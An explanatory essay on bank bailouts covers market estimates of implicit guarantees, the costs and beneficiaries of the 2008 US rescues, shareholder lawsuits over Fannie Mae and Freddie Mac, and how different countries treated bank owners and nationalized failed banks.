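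Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, measures insolvency risk more directly by using put options, which give their holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If a bank's shares trade at $50, an option to sell one at $2 is likely to pay out only if the bank collapses. If the option costs 4 cents, the implied chance of collapse is about 2 percent. Dividing a default-insurance fee of 0.48 percent by that 2 percent gives the expected loss for creditors if the bank collapses, which is 24 percent after allowing for a possible bailout. In his sample of 48 banks, this expected loss rose from about 11 percent in 2000–07 to about 21 percent in 2010–19.

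Falasconi then models how banks respond to their creditors. If investors begin to doubt a bailout, spreads rise, so banks borrow less and become less likely to default. If a bank's assets deteriorate, both spreads and the chance of default rise. Spreads at large US banks rose by 34 basis points between the years before 2008 and the years after 2010. He estimates that lower expectations of a bailout added 28 points and weaker finances added 18, while stricter capital rules subtracted about 12.

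Estimates of how likely a bailout is vary widely, but estimates of how far creditors' doubts about one have grown vary much less. In the 2019 version of their paper, Berndt and colleagues could not estimate the chance of a bailout both before and after the crisis, so they assumed a post-crisis figure and calculated the pre-crisis one from it.

| Estimate | Chance of a bailout before the crisis | Chance afterwards | Increase in the chance of no bailout |
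|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 2019, assuming 0% afterwards | 49% | 0% | 2 times |
| Berndt and colleagues, 2019, assuming 20% afterwards | 63% | 20% | 2.2 times |
| Berndt and colleagues, 2025 | About 95% | About 87% on average | About 2.6 times |
| Falasconi, 2026 | About 94% | 75%, later about 85% | About 4 times, later 2.5 |

This is because, in the formula, the fee is proportional to the chance of no bailout if insolvency risk and the share lost stay the same. Multiplying that chance by 2.6 would raise the fee by 160 percent, close to the published figure of 170. Prices are therefore better evidence for the claim that creditors' doubts about a bailout have more than doubled than for the claim that a bailout is still 87 percent likely. These percentages also differ from ordinary forecasts because market prices give extra weight to the outcomes that investors most want to insure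 against.

The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, cites the research as proof that implicit guarantees have weakened materially. It notes that default insurance on these banks cost about 0.25 percent in 2007 and 1 percent in 2022. This comparison does not control for insolvency risk, and the Forum does not mention that the model still implies a bailout is very likely. The Financial Stability Board, in a more guarded 2021 evaluation of the post-crisis reforms, concluded that indicators of moral hazard, the temptation to take risks at other people's expense, had improved but that gaps remained.

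European evidence suggests that such a change can reverse. *The Market–Implied Probability of European Government Intervention in Distressed Banks* (Neuberg, Glasserman and colleagues, 2016) used new terms in default-swap contracts to infer investors' expectations. Berndt and colleagues summarize this line of research as finding that bail-ins seemed to give more protection in 2014 to holders of senior bonds, who are repaid before other bondholders, but that this protection fell back in 2016.

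### What else could have raised borrowing costs

Creditors may have learned from the 2008 crisis that a bank can collapse much faster than its accounts suggest. If fear of such a collapse does not show up in the ordinary movements of a bank's share price, distance to default will understate the risk, and economists will mistake fear of insolvency for doubt about a bailout. Falasconi's method is less vulnerable to this problem because the options he uses pay out in that kind of collapse.

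Creditors may also expect to lose more when no bailout comes. The largest banks must now carry loss-absorbing debt, so some bondholders may rank lower for repayment. Berndt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that losses on big banks' debt are hard to estimate. Bondholders are worse off if these losses grow or if a bailout becomes less likely, but larger losses without a bailout do not mean that the government has become less willing to provide one.

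Problems in the market for default insurance seem a less likely explanation. Falasconi removed the effects of trading conditions and found that the increase after 2010 hardly changed. The increase was also concentrated among the globally important banks, whereas limits on what dealers could sell should have raised fees for other banks too. Many sellers of default insurance are financial firms that might fail in the same crisis, which should make the insurance less valuable and lower the fee. Falasconi considers this effect negligible because the sellers post collateral.

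Expectations of a rescue can also change with the type of emergency. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the chance of default implied by option prices jumped, but the cost of default insurance rose only modestly. Falasconi interprets this gap as a sign that investors temporarily thought a bailout more likely. That fits Farhi and Tirole's argument that a government is more willing to help when many banks are in trouble at once.

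### Why debt prices reveal little about owners

In the earlier example of a bank that lost 15, investors would have paid the same for its bonds whether they expected an unconditional guarantee or nationalization, though only the guarantee left the old shareholders in place. Debt prices can therefore show that investors expect the state to protect creditors, but not whether they expect it to remove the owners.

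The main models assume what happens to owners rather than testing it. In the 2019 version of Berndt and colleagues' model, the government takes all the shares in a bailout. The IMF calculations assume that shareholders lose everything in a default. The IMF economists acknowledge that some shareholders received help during the crisis, including through the US government's bank rescue programme and Britain's rescues of Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland. If investors expect such help, they pay more for the shares, the bank looks safer than it is, and the method underestimates the guarantee.

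Options on a bank's shares provide a partial check. If investors are sure that a rescue would leave shareholders with something, an option that pays out only when the shares are nearly worthless should cost almost nothing. Falasconi found that such options on Morgan Stanley traded at a substantial price in January 2009, and that the pattern of prices was what he would expect if a default would wipe out the shares. Investors evidently thought shareholders might lose everything, but we can't tell from the price whether they expected this in a rescue or in a bankruptcy.

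Even if a government always removes the owners of a failed bank, shareholders keep much of what the guarantee has already earned them, through dividends and shares sold before the crisis. In 2020 Duffie estimated that cheaper borrowing was worth about 31 percent of the pre-crisis market value of the most important US banks' shares. That figure is based on the earlier estimates, in which the chance of a bailout fell from 65 to about 20 percent.

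The IMF economists point out that managers whose pay includes shares or options also benefit from cheap borrowing. But a creditor who expects the state to repay a bond in full has little reason to care whether the state also dismisses the chief executive, so the bond's price provides almost no information about the managers' prospects.

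## Who bore the losses in the American rescues of 2008

The American rescues of 2008 give direct evidence of what happens to a rescued firm's owners, which bond prices do not. House prices had fallen, and firms that had lent or invested heavily in mortgages were running out of money. Between March and December the government helped to sell one investment bank, let another go bankrupt, took control of two huge mortgage companies and the insurer AIG, and put capital into hundreds of banks. Shareholders in the worst-hit firms usually lost nearly everything, while most of those firms' creditors lost nothing. Americans still disagree about whether the rescues cost the public anything.

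### Why the published costs range from a profit to trillions

Suppose the government lends 100 to a failing firm that has a 70 percent chance of recovering and repaying 110, and a 30 percent chance of collapsing and repaying only 20. The average repayment is 83, but a private investor would pay less for the loan, say 75, because the firm is most likely to collapse in a slump, when losses hurt most. The government has therefore given away 25. If the firm recovers, anyone who counts only the cash will report a profit of 10, while those who count all the money at risk will report a cost of 100.

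In *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, Lucas (2019) estimated the direct fair-value cost of the American rescues at about $500 billion, or 3.5 percent of GDP in 2009. She found that the largest direct beneficiaries were the unsecured creditors of financial firms, who had lent without collateral.

The choice of measure matters most for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shareholder-owned companies chartered by Congress that buy home loans from lenders, bundle them and guarantee the payments to investors. The Supreme Court said in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that they lost more in 2008 than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*, puts the fair-value cost of their rescue at $311 billion. But by 2014 the Treasury had paid them $187 billion and collected $245 billion, a cash profit of $58 billion. In 2006 Lucas and a co-author had put the expected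 cost of rescuing the two companies over ten years at only about $8 billion, because a rescue seemed unlikely.

Estimates in the trillions add up everything the government put at risk. Lucas cites a 2015 guest article in Forbes that put the total commitment at $16.8 trillion, as if every guarantee would be paid out and no loan repaid. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending put trillions of dollars at risk, but its fair-value cost was about $21 billion, partly because many loans were short-term and well secured. At the other extreme, the news organization ProPublica counted a cash profit for the government of $97 billion by September 2018. A Treasury report covered by Insurance Journal (2010) put the cost of all the interventions at under 1 percent of GDP, less than a third of Lucas's figure.

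Lucas's total is less exact than it looks. More than three-fifths of it is the Fannie and Freddie figure, an official estimate made about a year after the rescue. Her $10 billion for extra deposit insurance assumes a 10 percent chance that the FDIC would draw its whole $500 billion credit line and fail to repay a fifth of it, and she admits that these numbers are arbitrary. She also uses fair value, which prices the government's risk at what private investors would charge to bear it. If a government can bear risk more cheaply, the cost was lower. Lucas answers that taxpayers eventually cover any losses, so they bear the risk much as shareholders would. The total could also be too low, because governments also rescue firms through special tax breaks and relief from regulation, which such tallies rarely include (Block 2010, *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*).

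The best-known rescue fund was the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), for which Congress authorized $700 billion in October 2008. Lucas estimates its fair-value cost at $90 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (2024), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, published its final count after the last investment had been repaid:

| Use of TARP money | Paid out, $ billion | Final result for the public, $ billion |
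|---|---|---|
| Main programme of capital for banks | 205 | Gain of 16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | Gain of 8 |
| AIG | 68 | Loss of 15 |
| Carmakers | 80 | Loss of 12 |
| Investment partnerships | 19 | Gain of 3 |
| Mortgage relief | 31 | Loss of 31 |
| Total, including small programmes | 444 | Loss of 31 |

An early estimate in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Troubled Asset Relief Program* put the losses at about $36 billion on AIG and $34 billion on the carmakers. The final result was near the low end of what officials had thought possible, so it is a poor measure of the original risk. The result also depends on which accounts are included. TARP lost money on AIG, but in 2012 the Treasury announced a profit of $22.7 billion on the whole AIG rescue, because the government had also received AIG shares in return for a Federal Reserve loan outside TARP.

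### Who gained from the October 2008 bank plan

On 13 October 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the largest banks that the government would buy $125 billion of their preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares. The government would also guarantee their new debt for three years and insure all deposits that paid no interest.

The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated who gained from the announcement by measuring how share prices and the cost of insuring each bank's debt changed between 10 and 14 October. They used the change at GE Capital, the largest financial firm outside the plan, to remove general market movements from the debt figures. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *Paulson's Gift*, bondholders gained $120.5 billion and ordinary shareholders lost $2.8 billion. With smaller gains on preferred shares and derivatives,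 the total gain to the banks' investors and trading partners was about $130 billion. The plan cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion, which left a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. The economists think this benefit came from stopping a run by the banks' short-term lenders.

JPMorgan Chase's shareholders lost $34 billion, while those of Citigroup and Goldman Sachs gained about $8 billion each. Paulson's plan therefore did not benefit bank owners as a group, though it helped the owners of some weak banks. The plan may account for less of the bondholders' gain than estimated, because European governments announced large rescues over the same weekend. Using GE Capital for comparison removes only the effect those rescues had on financial firms in general.

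Taxpayers could have had a better deal. The government accepted 5 percent a year on its preferred shares in the banks. Three weeks earlier, the investor Warren Buffett had bought preferred shares in Goldman Sachs that paid 10 percent, and he also got the right to buy ordinary shares at 8 percent below the market price. On his terms, the government would have collected 30 to 40 percent of the value its plan created, at no net cost. But it wanted every large bank to take part, and it gave strong and weak banks the same terms. The identical terms count against the prediction that owners with no other source of money are treated more harshly.

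### Which shareholders lost

The state did not protect the owners of most of the firms that failed. The table shows what happened to the people with a stake in eight of them.

| Firm | Old shareholders | Creditors | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | Got $10 a share, down from over $170 in early 2007 | Lost nothing | Lost his post in the sale |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | Kept their shares, lost control and dividends | Lost nothing | Both dismissed |
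| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Lost everything | Parent company's bondholders lost more than half | Lost his post as the firm closed |
| AIG, September 2008 | Kept about 20 percent of the company, later about 8 percent | Lost nothing | Replaced |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | Lost nearly everything | Depositors lost nothing, bondholders lost heavily | Lost his post after 17 days |
| Citigroup, late 2008 | Kept about a quarter of the company | Lost nothing | Stayed until 2012 |
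| General Motors, June 2009 | Lost everything | Bondholders got 10 percent of the new company, plus rights to buy more | Forced out before the bankruptcy |

Bear Stearns's shareholders did somewhat better than officials intended. JPMorgan first agreed to pay $2 a share, with the Federal Reserve financing about $30 billion of the Bear assets that were hardest to sell. But the contract obliged JPMorgan to keep guaranteeing Bear's trades even if the shareholders rejected the sale. This gave the shareholders bargaining power, and JPMorgan raised its offer to $10.

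The claim that the rescues protected owners is closest to the truth for Citigroup. The Treasury put in $45 billion, and the government agreed to share losses on about $300 billion of assets. In 2009 the Treasury and private investors exchanged preferred shares for ordinary ones, which reduced the existing shareholders' stake to about a quarter. Their shares had traded above $50 in 2007 and fell to about $1 in March 2009. The rescue was still valuable to them, because a bankruptcy would probably have left them nothing, and they kept their share of any recovery.

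Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, shows how much the available procedure mattered. It had $307 billion in assets, mostly in ordinary American banking. Regulators closed it on a Thursday evening, and the FDIC sold its business to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion, so its branches opened the next morning under a new owner. Citigroup was about six times larger and operated worldwide. No rival could easily have bought it, and the FDIC had no legal power to wind up its holding company. This contrast fits the theory that owners fare worse where the state can replace them, though Citigroup's greater importance could also explain it.

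No special resolution law covered General Motors, but the government achieved much the same result through the bankruptcy courts. A new company, about 61 percent owned by the Treasury, bought the good assets and left the old shareholders in the old company. The business emerged from bankruptcy in 40 days. The factories could run without the old shareholders, though they needed money and customers who trusted the firm to honour its warranties.

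No resolution procedure or buyer was available for AIG, yet its owners lost most of their company at once. After a group of banks failed to arrange a private loan, the Federal Reserve offered $85 billion in return for 79.9 percent of the company. The board had only a few hours to choose between that and bankruptcy. The shareholders' lack of a good alternative seems to have mattered more here than who could run the firm.

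### Why AIG's trading partners got full payment

AIG had sold insurance against losses on mortgage securities to many of the world's largest banks. As the securities fell in value, the banks demanded collateral, and AIG ran out of cash. In November 2008 a company set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought the securities from the banks, which in return cancelled the insurance. The banks received about $27 billion and kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already handed over, for a total of $62 billion, the full face value of the securities.

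TARP's special inspector general investigated these payments in 2009. The largest recipients were Société Générale, with about $16.5 billion including collateral, and Goldman Sachs, with about $14 billion. New York Fed officials had asked eight of the banks to accept less, but only UBS was willing, offering to give up 2 percent if the others did the same. The French bank regulator objected to any concession by French banks. The officials did not think they could credibly threaten to let AIG go bankrupt, since they had just rescued it to prevent that.

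Most creditors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had no legal promise of rescue. Their identities are largely unknown, though they included foreign governments. Lucas cites a newspaper report that China held $454 billion of long-term debt from American government agencies and similar bodies in mid-2009. She had found no study of who ultimately benefited from the rescues of financial firms' creditors, so it is hard to tell whether the rescues transferred money from the poor to the rich.

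Creditors did lose money at Lehman Brothers, Washington Mutual and General Motors. The General Motors case suggests why the government was usually more generous to the creditors of financial firms. General Motors' bondholders could not withdraw their money overnight, and the company kept building cars despite their losses. A bank's short-term lenders can withdraw their money within hours, and officials feared that losses at one bank would start a run on others. Long-term bondholders at Citigroup and AIG could not run either, but they also escaped losses because officials had no quick way to separate them from short-term lenders and, after Lehman, were unwilling to experiment.

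### What executives had already taken out

Managers could lose their jobs and most of their shares and still come out ahead. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, studied the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers. Between 2000 and 2008, Bear's executives received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and Lehman's received about $1 billion. These sums far exceeded the value of the shares the executives had held at the start of the period, and neither firm recovered the bonuses when it collapsed. Shareholders who bought in 2000 and held on lost nearly everything.

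Executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had already turned part of their gains into cash, which they kept when their firms collapsed. This weakens the argument that they must have thought their firms were safe because they had so much to lose, but it does not show that they foresaw the collapse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that bank chief executives generally had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and lost heavily on them. James Cayne, Bear's former chief executive, sold a holding once worth about $1 billion for $61 million.

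Removing a chief executive was easier than doing without specialists. In March 2009, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to keep staff in the unit that had nearly destroyed it. Edward Liddy, the chief executive the government had brought in, said he found the payments distasteful but needed people who could unwind about $1.6 trillion of complicated contracts. Members of Congress were furious, and some employees gave the money back. As with Continental Illinois's loan staff, the payments fit Hart and Moore's theory, because AIG's traders could withhold knowledge that its shareholders did not have.

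### How little reached homeowners

The property-data firm CoreLogic counted almost 8 million completed foreclosures in the United States between 2007 and 2016, in which lenders took the homes of borrowers who could not pay. The Treasury had announced $50 billion of TARP money for mortgage relief but spent only $31.4 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The government hoped its main programme for reducing monthly payments would help 3 to 4 million homeowners, but fewer than 2 million received a permanent reduction.

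The Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010) gave lower participation in the mortgage programmes as one reason for the fall in TARP's estimated cost to taxpayers. A low total cost can therefore reflect a failure to help homeowners as well as a well-designed rescue. Mortgage relief also looks like the most expensive part of TARP because it consisted mostly of grants, whereas the banks received investments that they had to repay.

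In 2008 Congress also let the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government mortgage insurer, guarantee up to $300 billion of new loans for struggling borrowers if their lenders first reduced the debt to 90 percent of the home's value. Lucas estimated, from the size of the mortgage market and the likely number of willing lenders, that the programme might have covered $16.8 billion of loans, but actual participation was much lower. Lenders could refuse, and each household was too small for its default to threaten anyone else, although millions of defaults together had caused the crisis.

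Homeowners did benefit in other ways. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept financing mortgages, and Lucas counts about $60 billion in subsidies to borrowers whose loans the FHA had insured for too low a premium. But many of the people who lost their homes could not take out a new loan.

### The owners' lawsuits

Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder before the rescue, sued the government in 2011. Maurice Greenberg, who controlled Starr and had run AIG until 2005, argued that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand 79.9 percent of a company in return for a loan. In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler agreed and added that the government had treated AIG more harshly than other firms. But he awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the finding of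 illegality in 2017, ruling that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. AIG's board had already decided not to sue.

In 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), the new regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, became their conservator, with power to run them. The Treasury promised the companies capital in return for a dividend of 10 percent a year on what it put in. When they earned too little to pay the dividend, they drew money from the Treasury and paid it straight back. Shareholders complained about a later change. In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a payment of everything the companies had above a small reserve.

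Profits then recovered strongly. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion, compared with the $19 billion they would have owed under the old dividend. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2026), the new terms had cost them an extra $151.2 billion by the end of 2022. Nielson (2021) quotes a remark from the Supreme Court hearing in *Collins v. Yellen* that giving the companies' net worth to the Treasury amounted to "nationalizing the company".

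The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the shareholders' main claim in 2021. It held that the 2008 rescue law let the FHFA put the public's interests ahead of the companies' and barred courts from interfering with the agency's actions as conservator. It also ruled that the law unconstitutionally limited the president's power to dismiss the agency's director, but left lower courts to decide whether shareholders were owed anything as a result.

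The shareholders had more success with a claim for breach of contract. A jury found that the new dividend unfairly defeated their reasonable expectations, and in July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a judgment of $812 million, including interest. The court said the bar on interfering with the conservator did not rule out damages for breach of contract. But the award was about half a percent of the extra $151.2 billion, and the court refused to let one group of investors seek $48 billion. The shareholders did not get back their dividends or control of the companies. In a separate case, *Judge slams delays in revived 2008 Freddie Mac fraud lawsuit* (Martinez, 2026) reports that a pension fund may again pursue claims that Freddie Mac and its leaders misled investors about risky loans. Freddie Mac has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Freddie Mac Asks 6th Circ. To Rehear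 Financial Crisis Case*.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are still in conservatorship after 18 years. Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows a net worth of $116.5 billion at the end of June, but the companies' profits now increase the amount the Treasury can claim ahead of other shareholders. Their directors owe legal duties only to the FHFA. Under this arrangement, Fannie Mae financed about 802,000 home purchases, refinancings and rental units in the first half of 2026, which is strong evidence that its critical function does not depend on its private owners.

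Those owners have repeatedly hoped to get the companies back. In October 2025 Bill Pulte, who heads the FHFA and chairs both boards, expected a public share offering the following year (Inman, 2025). A year later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November, Pascus (2026) was describing the effort as a failure in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

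## How countries treated bank owners, and when they nationalized

In October 2008 the British and American governments each wanted all their large banks to take public capital together, so that no bank would look weak for accepting it. The American government succeeded, but the British government did not, because a healthy bank with most of its business abroad could refuse. Banks that had already failed did not have that choice, and several governments took them from their owners.

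### Why HSBC could refuse public capital and JPMorgan could not

Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (2014) compares how Britain, the United States, France and Germany designed their rescues. The comparison of Britain and the US is the most useful here because the two governments had similar aims and both faced some banks that could manage without help. These banks differed in how much of their business was within their government's reach. In a summary of the research, Culpepper puts the British share of HSBC's business at 20 percent. JPMorgan Chase earned more than 70 percent of its revenue in the US, and Wells Fargo earned all of its revenue there.

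HSBC rejected the capital that Britain planned to inject across the banking industry, and the plan collapsed. Regulators can punish a bank long after a dispute, for instance by blocking a merger, but British regulators could threaten only about a fifth of HSBC's business in this way, while American regulators could threaten all of Wells Fargo's. Culpepper and Reinke call HSBC's leverage structural power, which comes from a firm's place in the economy and not from its lobbyists. HSBC used this power deliberately in a negotiation, whereas most writers on the subject think of it as automatic, because governments adjust their policies to keep investment from leaving.

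American officials explicitly pressured large banks to accept government capital. On 13 October Paulson met the heads of nine large financial firms in Washington. Central Banking's *US offers $250bn in capital, markets shrug* reported that he called them "healthy institutions" taking part for the good of the economy, and the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Joint statement* (2008) described the programme as voluntary. But Paulson's talking points, which the campaign group Judicial Watch later sued to obtain, included a warning for any reluctant chief executive that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". Reuters' *Documents on Paulson, bankers' meeting released* concluded that the banks had no choice. Wells Fargo's chairman, Richard Kovacevich, objected that his bank did not need the money, but all nine firms signed that day.

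Besides preferred shares, the government received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. They covered shares worth 15 percent of the sum invested. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo each took $25 billion, so the warrants on each bank covered $3.75 billion of shares. If the share price rose by 40 percent, the government could buy those shares for $3.75 billion and sell them for $5.25 billion, a gain of $1.5 billion. Including strong banks therefore gave the public a larger stake in the recovery the rescue was meant to produce.

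By 2014, according to Culpepper, the US had made $8 billion to $10 billion on its investments in banks, while Britain had a paper loss of about $14 billion on Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS. He attributes the difference to the American government's power to make healthy banks join the bailout, but that can explain only part of it. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo brought the Treasury roughly $4 billion in dividends and warrant sales, less than a fifth of the gap between the two countries. RBS accounts for much more. The British state bought ordinary shares in what was one of the worst-hit banks, and by the time it sold the last of them in 2025 it had recovered about £35 billion of the £45.5 billion it put in. A cash profit is also a poor measure of whether the public got a fair price for its risk, as the American accounts showed.

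Barclays, which did more of its business in Britain than HSBC did, also avoided state ownership. It raised about £7 billion, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, on more expensive terms than the government offered. This supports the prediction that owners with another source of money can avoid harsh terms. Strong American banks could probably have found private investors too, but their regulators' threat made that option useless.

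The US government had more power over its banks than the British government did, but it was gentler to the people who ran them. None of the nine American chief executives lost his job in the October deal, while the heads of RBS and HBOS were both forced out. Paulson used his power to get strong banks to take part, and mild terms made it easier for them to agree. A government that can coerce a firm's owners may therefore have priorities other than punishing them.

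### How banks gained by refusing to act together

Suppose a bank's failure would cost each of its six rivals 10 and the rest of the country 100, and a rescue would cost 30. The rivals would gain by splitting the rescue at 5 each. But the government would rather pay 30 than let the country lose 100, so each rival does even better by refusing to pay and waiting. Woll argues in *The power of inaction* that banks in several countries profited by waiting in this way in 2008. She interviewed bankers and lawmakers and compared three pairs of similar countries: the US and Britain, France and Germany, and Ireland and Denmark. Governments could negotiate a contribution from banks that organized themselves, but otherwise had to act alone.

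Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, gives figures for the four continental and Irish cases.

| Country | What the banks did together | Public commitment at first, share of GDP | Net result for the public by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ran a joint lending body and all took state capital | 18% | Gain of €2.4 billion, or 0.1% of GDP |
| Germany | Negotiated, then fell out | 25% | Loss of €16.6 billion, or 0.7% of GDP |
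| Denmark | Paid into a common fund that the state backed | 256% | Gain of €0.7 billion, or 0.3% of GDP |
| Ireland | Nothing | 328% | Loss of €35.7 billion, or 22.3% of GDP |

France had only a handful of large banks, whose heads all worked in Paris and talked every day during the crisis. With the government's backing, they set up a body that raised money on the markets and lent it to banks against collateral. But this cooperation broke down in 2009, when the healthier banks refused a second joint injection of capital. Germany's commercial, cooperative and savings banks had separate associations and felt little solidarity. After taking part in the talks on a national plan, Josef Ackermann of Deutsche Bank said he would be ashamed to take public money. Danish banks had a rescue fund from the Nordic crisis of the 1990s, which they expanded in return for unlimited deposit guarantees.

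These totals stop in 2011, so they leave out the billions of euros France later lost on Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, and make France's result look better than it was. But Ireland's loss was so large that later revisions could hardly change its place in the comparison.

Woll disagrees with Culpepper and Reinke about why banks could refuse government capital. According to *Explaining Variations in Bailout Policies* (Barnes and Wilmarth 2016), Woll thinks the health of the leading banks was decisive, because a bank that needs no help can walk away. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were also healthy but had to sign, which favours Culpepper and Reinke. Deutsche Bank fits either account, since it was fairly healthy and earned only 27 percent of its income in Germany. Woll has better evidence from September, the month before the Washington meeting, when American officials failed to persuade the large banks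 to rescue Lehman Brothers together. She also counts accepting compulsory capital as collective action, so in her terms the American banks that refused to act together in September were made to act together in October.

Culpepper and Reinke also disagree with Woll about whether the American or British government did better. Culpepper and Reinke judge the rescues by what taxpayers got back and prefer the American one. Woll judges them by their terms and thinks the United States was lenient with its banks, while Britain imposed conditions on the banks that needed help. According to *The power of inaction review* (2016), she considers the British rescue a relative success for the public. The two verdicts are compatible, because a government can impose strict terms on a bank and still lose money if the bank turns out to be worth less than the government paid.

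Ireland is the hardest case for Woll to explain. All three of its main banks desperately needed help, which in her account should have made them cooperate. Two reviewers, Barnes and Wilmarth, think political influence explains why they did not. Irish banks had close allies among property developers, who had great influence over the government, and regulators had long treated the banks gently. They also cite American research in which each dollar that banks had spent on lobbying in the five years before the rescue was associated with about $500 of extra support. That research can't settle the question for Ireland, where the banks may simply have had little money to contribute because they were close to insolvency. The Irish government considered having the other two banks fund a credit line for Anglo Irish, the weakest of the three, but dropped the idea.

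Governments could also threaten banks. Reinke (2016), in *The Power of Banks and Governments*, objects that governments could impose punitive conditions without waiting for banks to cooperate. Jensen (2016), in *Comment on The Power of Inaction by Cornelia Woll*, finds evidence in the US and Germany that a government can also threaten to do nothing. That threat works only if banks believe the government could bear the consequences, and few believed this after Lehman collapsed.

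The force of a bank's threat depends on whether officials believe it. In *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK* (2017), Bell and Hindmoor describe how British banks warned after the financial crisis that stricter capital rules would reduce lending. The warnings had some effect at first, but the Bank of England gained new powers and expertise, its officials came to doubt the argument, and Britain adopted some of the world's toughest capital standards. The public was also angry at the banks during this period, and Bell and Hindmoor acknowledge that it is difficult to separate the effects of these factors.

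Threats to leave the country had more influence. In 2015, while HSBC was openly considering moving its headquarters, the government announced cuts to a tax on banks' worldwide balance sheets and introduced a new tax on profits earned in Britain. HSBC, the largest payer of the balance-sheet tax, kept its headquarters in the country.

### Who lost their banks

The owners of a bank that cannot open tomorrow without public money can make no comparable threat. Left-wing and right-wing governments have taken such banks from their owners, in both rich and poor countries.

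| Bank | Trigger | Old shareholders | Who ran it next | Return to private hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's three largest commercial banks, 1991–93 | Loan losses used up their capital | Lost their shares | New boards and chief executives | Two fully sold by 2000; the state kept about a third of DnB |
| Gota Bank, Sweden, 1992 | Its parent company went bankrupt | Lost everything | Nordbanken, a state-owned bank that absorbed it | The state sold its last shares in the successor, Nordea, in 2013 |
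| Long-Term Credit Bank, Japan, 1998 | Bad property loans | Got nothing | Takashi Anzai, a former central bank official | Sold to an American-led group in 2000 |
| Northern Rock, Britain, 2008 | A run, then no acceptable buyer | Got nothing | Ron Sandler, former head of the Lloyd's insurance market | Main business sold to Virgin Money in 2012 |
| RBS, Britain, 2008 | Lenders withdrew | Kept about 16 percent at the lowest point | Stephen Hester, head of a property company | The state sold its last shares in 2025 |
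| Anglo Irish, Ireland, 2009 | Property losses, a scandal and fleeing deposits | Lost everything | Mike Aynsley, an Australian banker | None; the state closed it in 2013 |
| PrivatBank, Ukraine, 2016 | A hole of about $5.5 billion in its accounts | Got one hryvnia | Oleksandr Shlapak, a former finance minister | Still state-owned in 2025 |

Norwegian banks lent heavily during a boom in the 1980s. When their losses exceeded their capital, parliament gave the government power to cancel the old shares even if the shareholders voted against it. The Swedish state, which already owned most of Nordbanken, bought out the private minority in 1992 for 21 kronor a share, the price of a share issue the year before, but Gota Bank's shareholders got nothing. A third Swedish bank, SEB, discussed public support, but its owners put in new money themselves and kept the bank.

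The Japanese state removed the owners of the Long-Term Credit Bank and then sold it on very good terms to a group led by the American firm Ripplewood. The group paid ¥1 billion and added about ¥120 billion of capital. Few others wanted to buy the bank, so the government agreed to take back any loan that lost a fifth or more of its value within three years. The new owners renamed the bank Shinsei and made a large profit when they sold part of it on the stock market in 2004. A government that can easily remove a bank's owners may still be in a weak position when it looks for new ones, especially if many banks are in trouble.

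At RBS the state bought new shares and did not cancel the old ones. It owned about 58 percent of the bank by the end of 2008 and about 84 percent after further support in 2009. The old shareholders had lost most of their money, but unlike Northern Rock's, they still had shares they could sell. Fred Goodwin, the chief executive who had led RBS through its expansion, resigned as part of the rescue.

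Anglo Irish Bank had specialized in lending to property developers. In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed almost all the debts of its main banks, including Anglo. Three months later Anglo's chairman, Seán FitzPatrick, resigned after admitting that he had concealed large loans the bank had made to him, and depositors kept withdrawing their money. The state nationalized the bank in January 2009 and eventually put in about €29 billion, most of which it never recovered. Nationalization removed the owners, but the state had already promised to pay the creditors, so the public bore nearly all the losses.

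PrivatBank is the strongest evidence that a state can remove a powerful owner. It held more than a third of Ukrainian households' deposits and was owned by Ihor Kolomoisky and Hennadiy Boholiubov. Kolomoisky also controlled a leading television channel, had governed a large region and had paid for volunteer battalions in the war with Russian-backed forces. The central bank found that nearly all the bank's corporate loans had gone to companies connected to its owners. The owners failed to repair the bank's finances, and the finance ministry took it over in December 2016, while its branches and payment cards continued to work.

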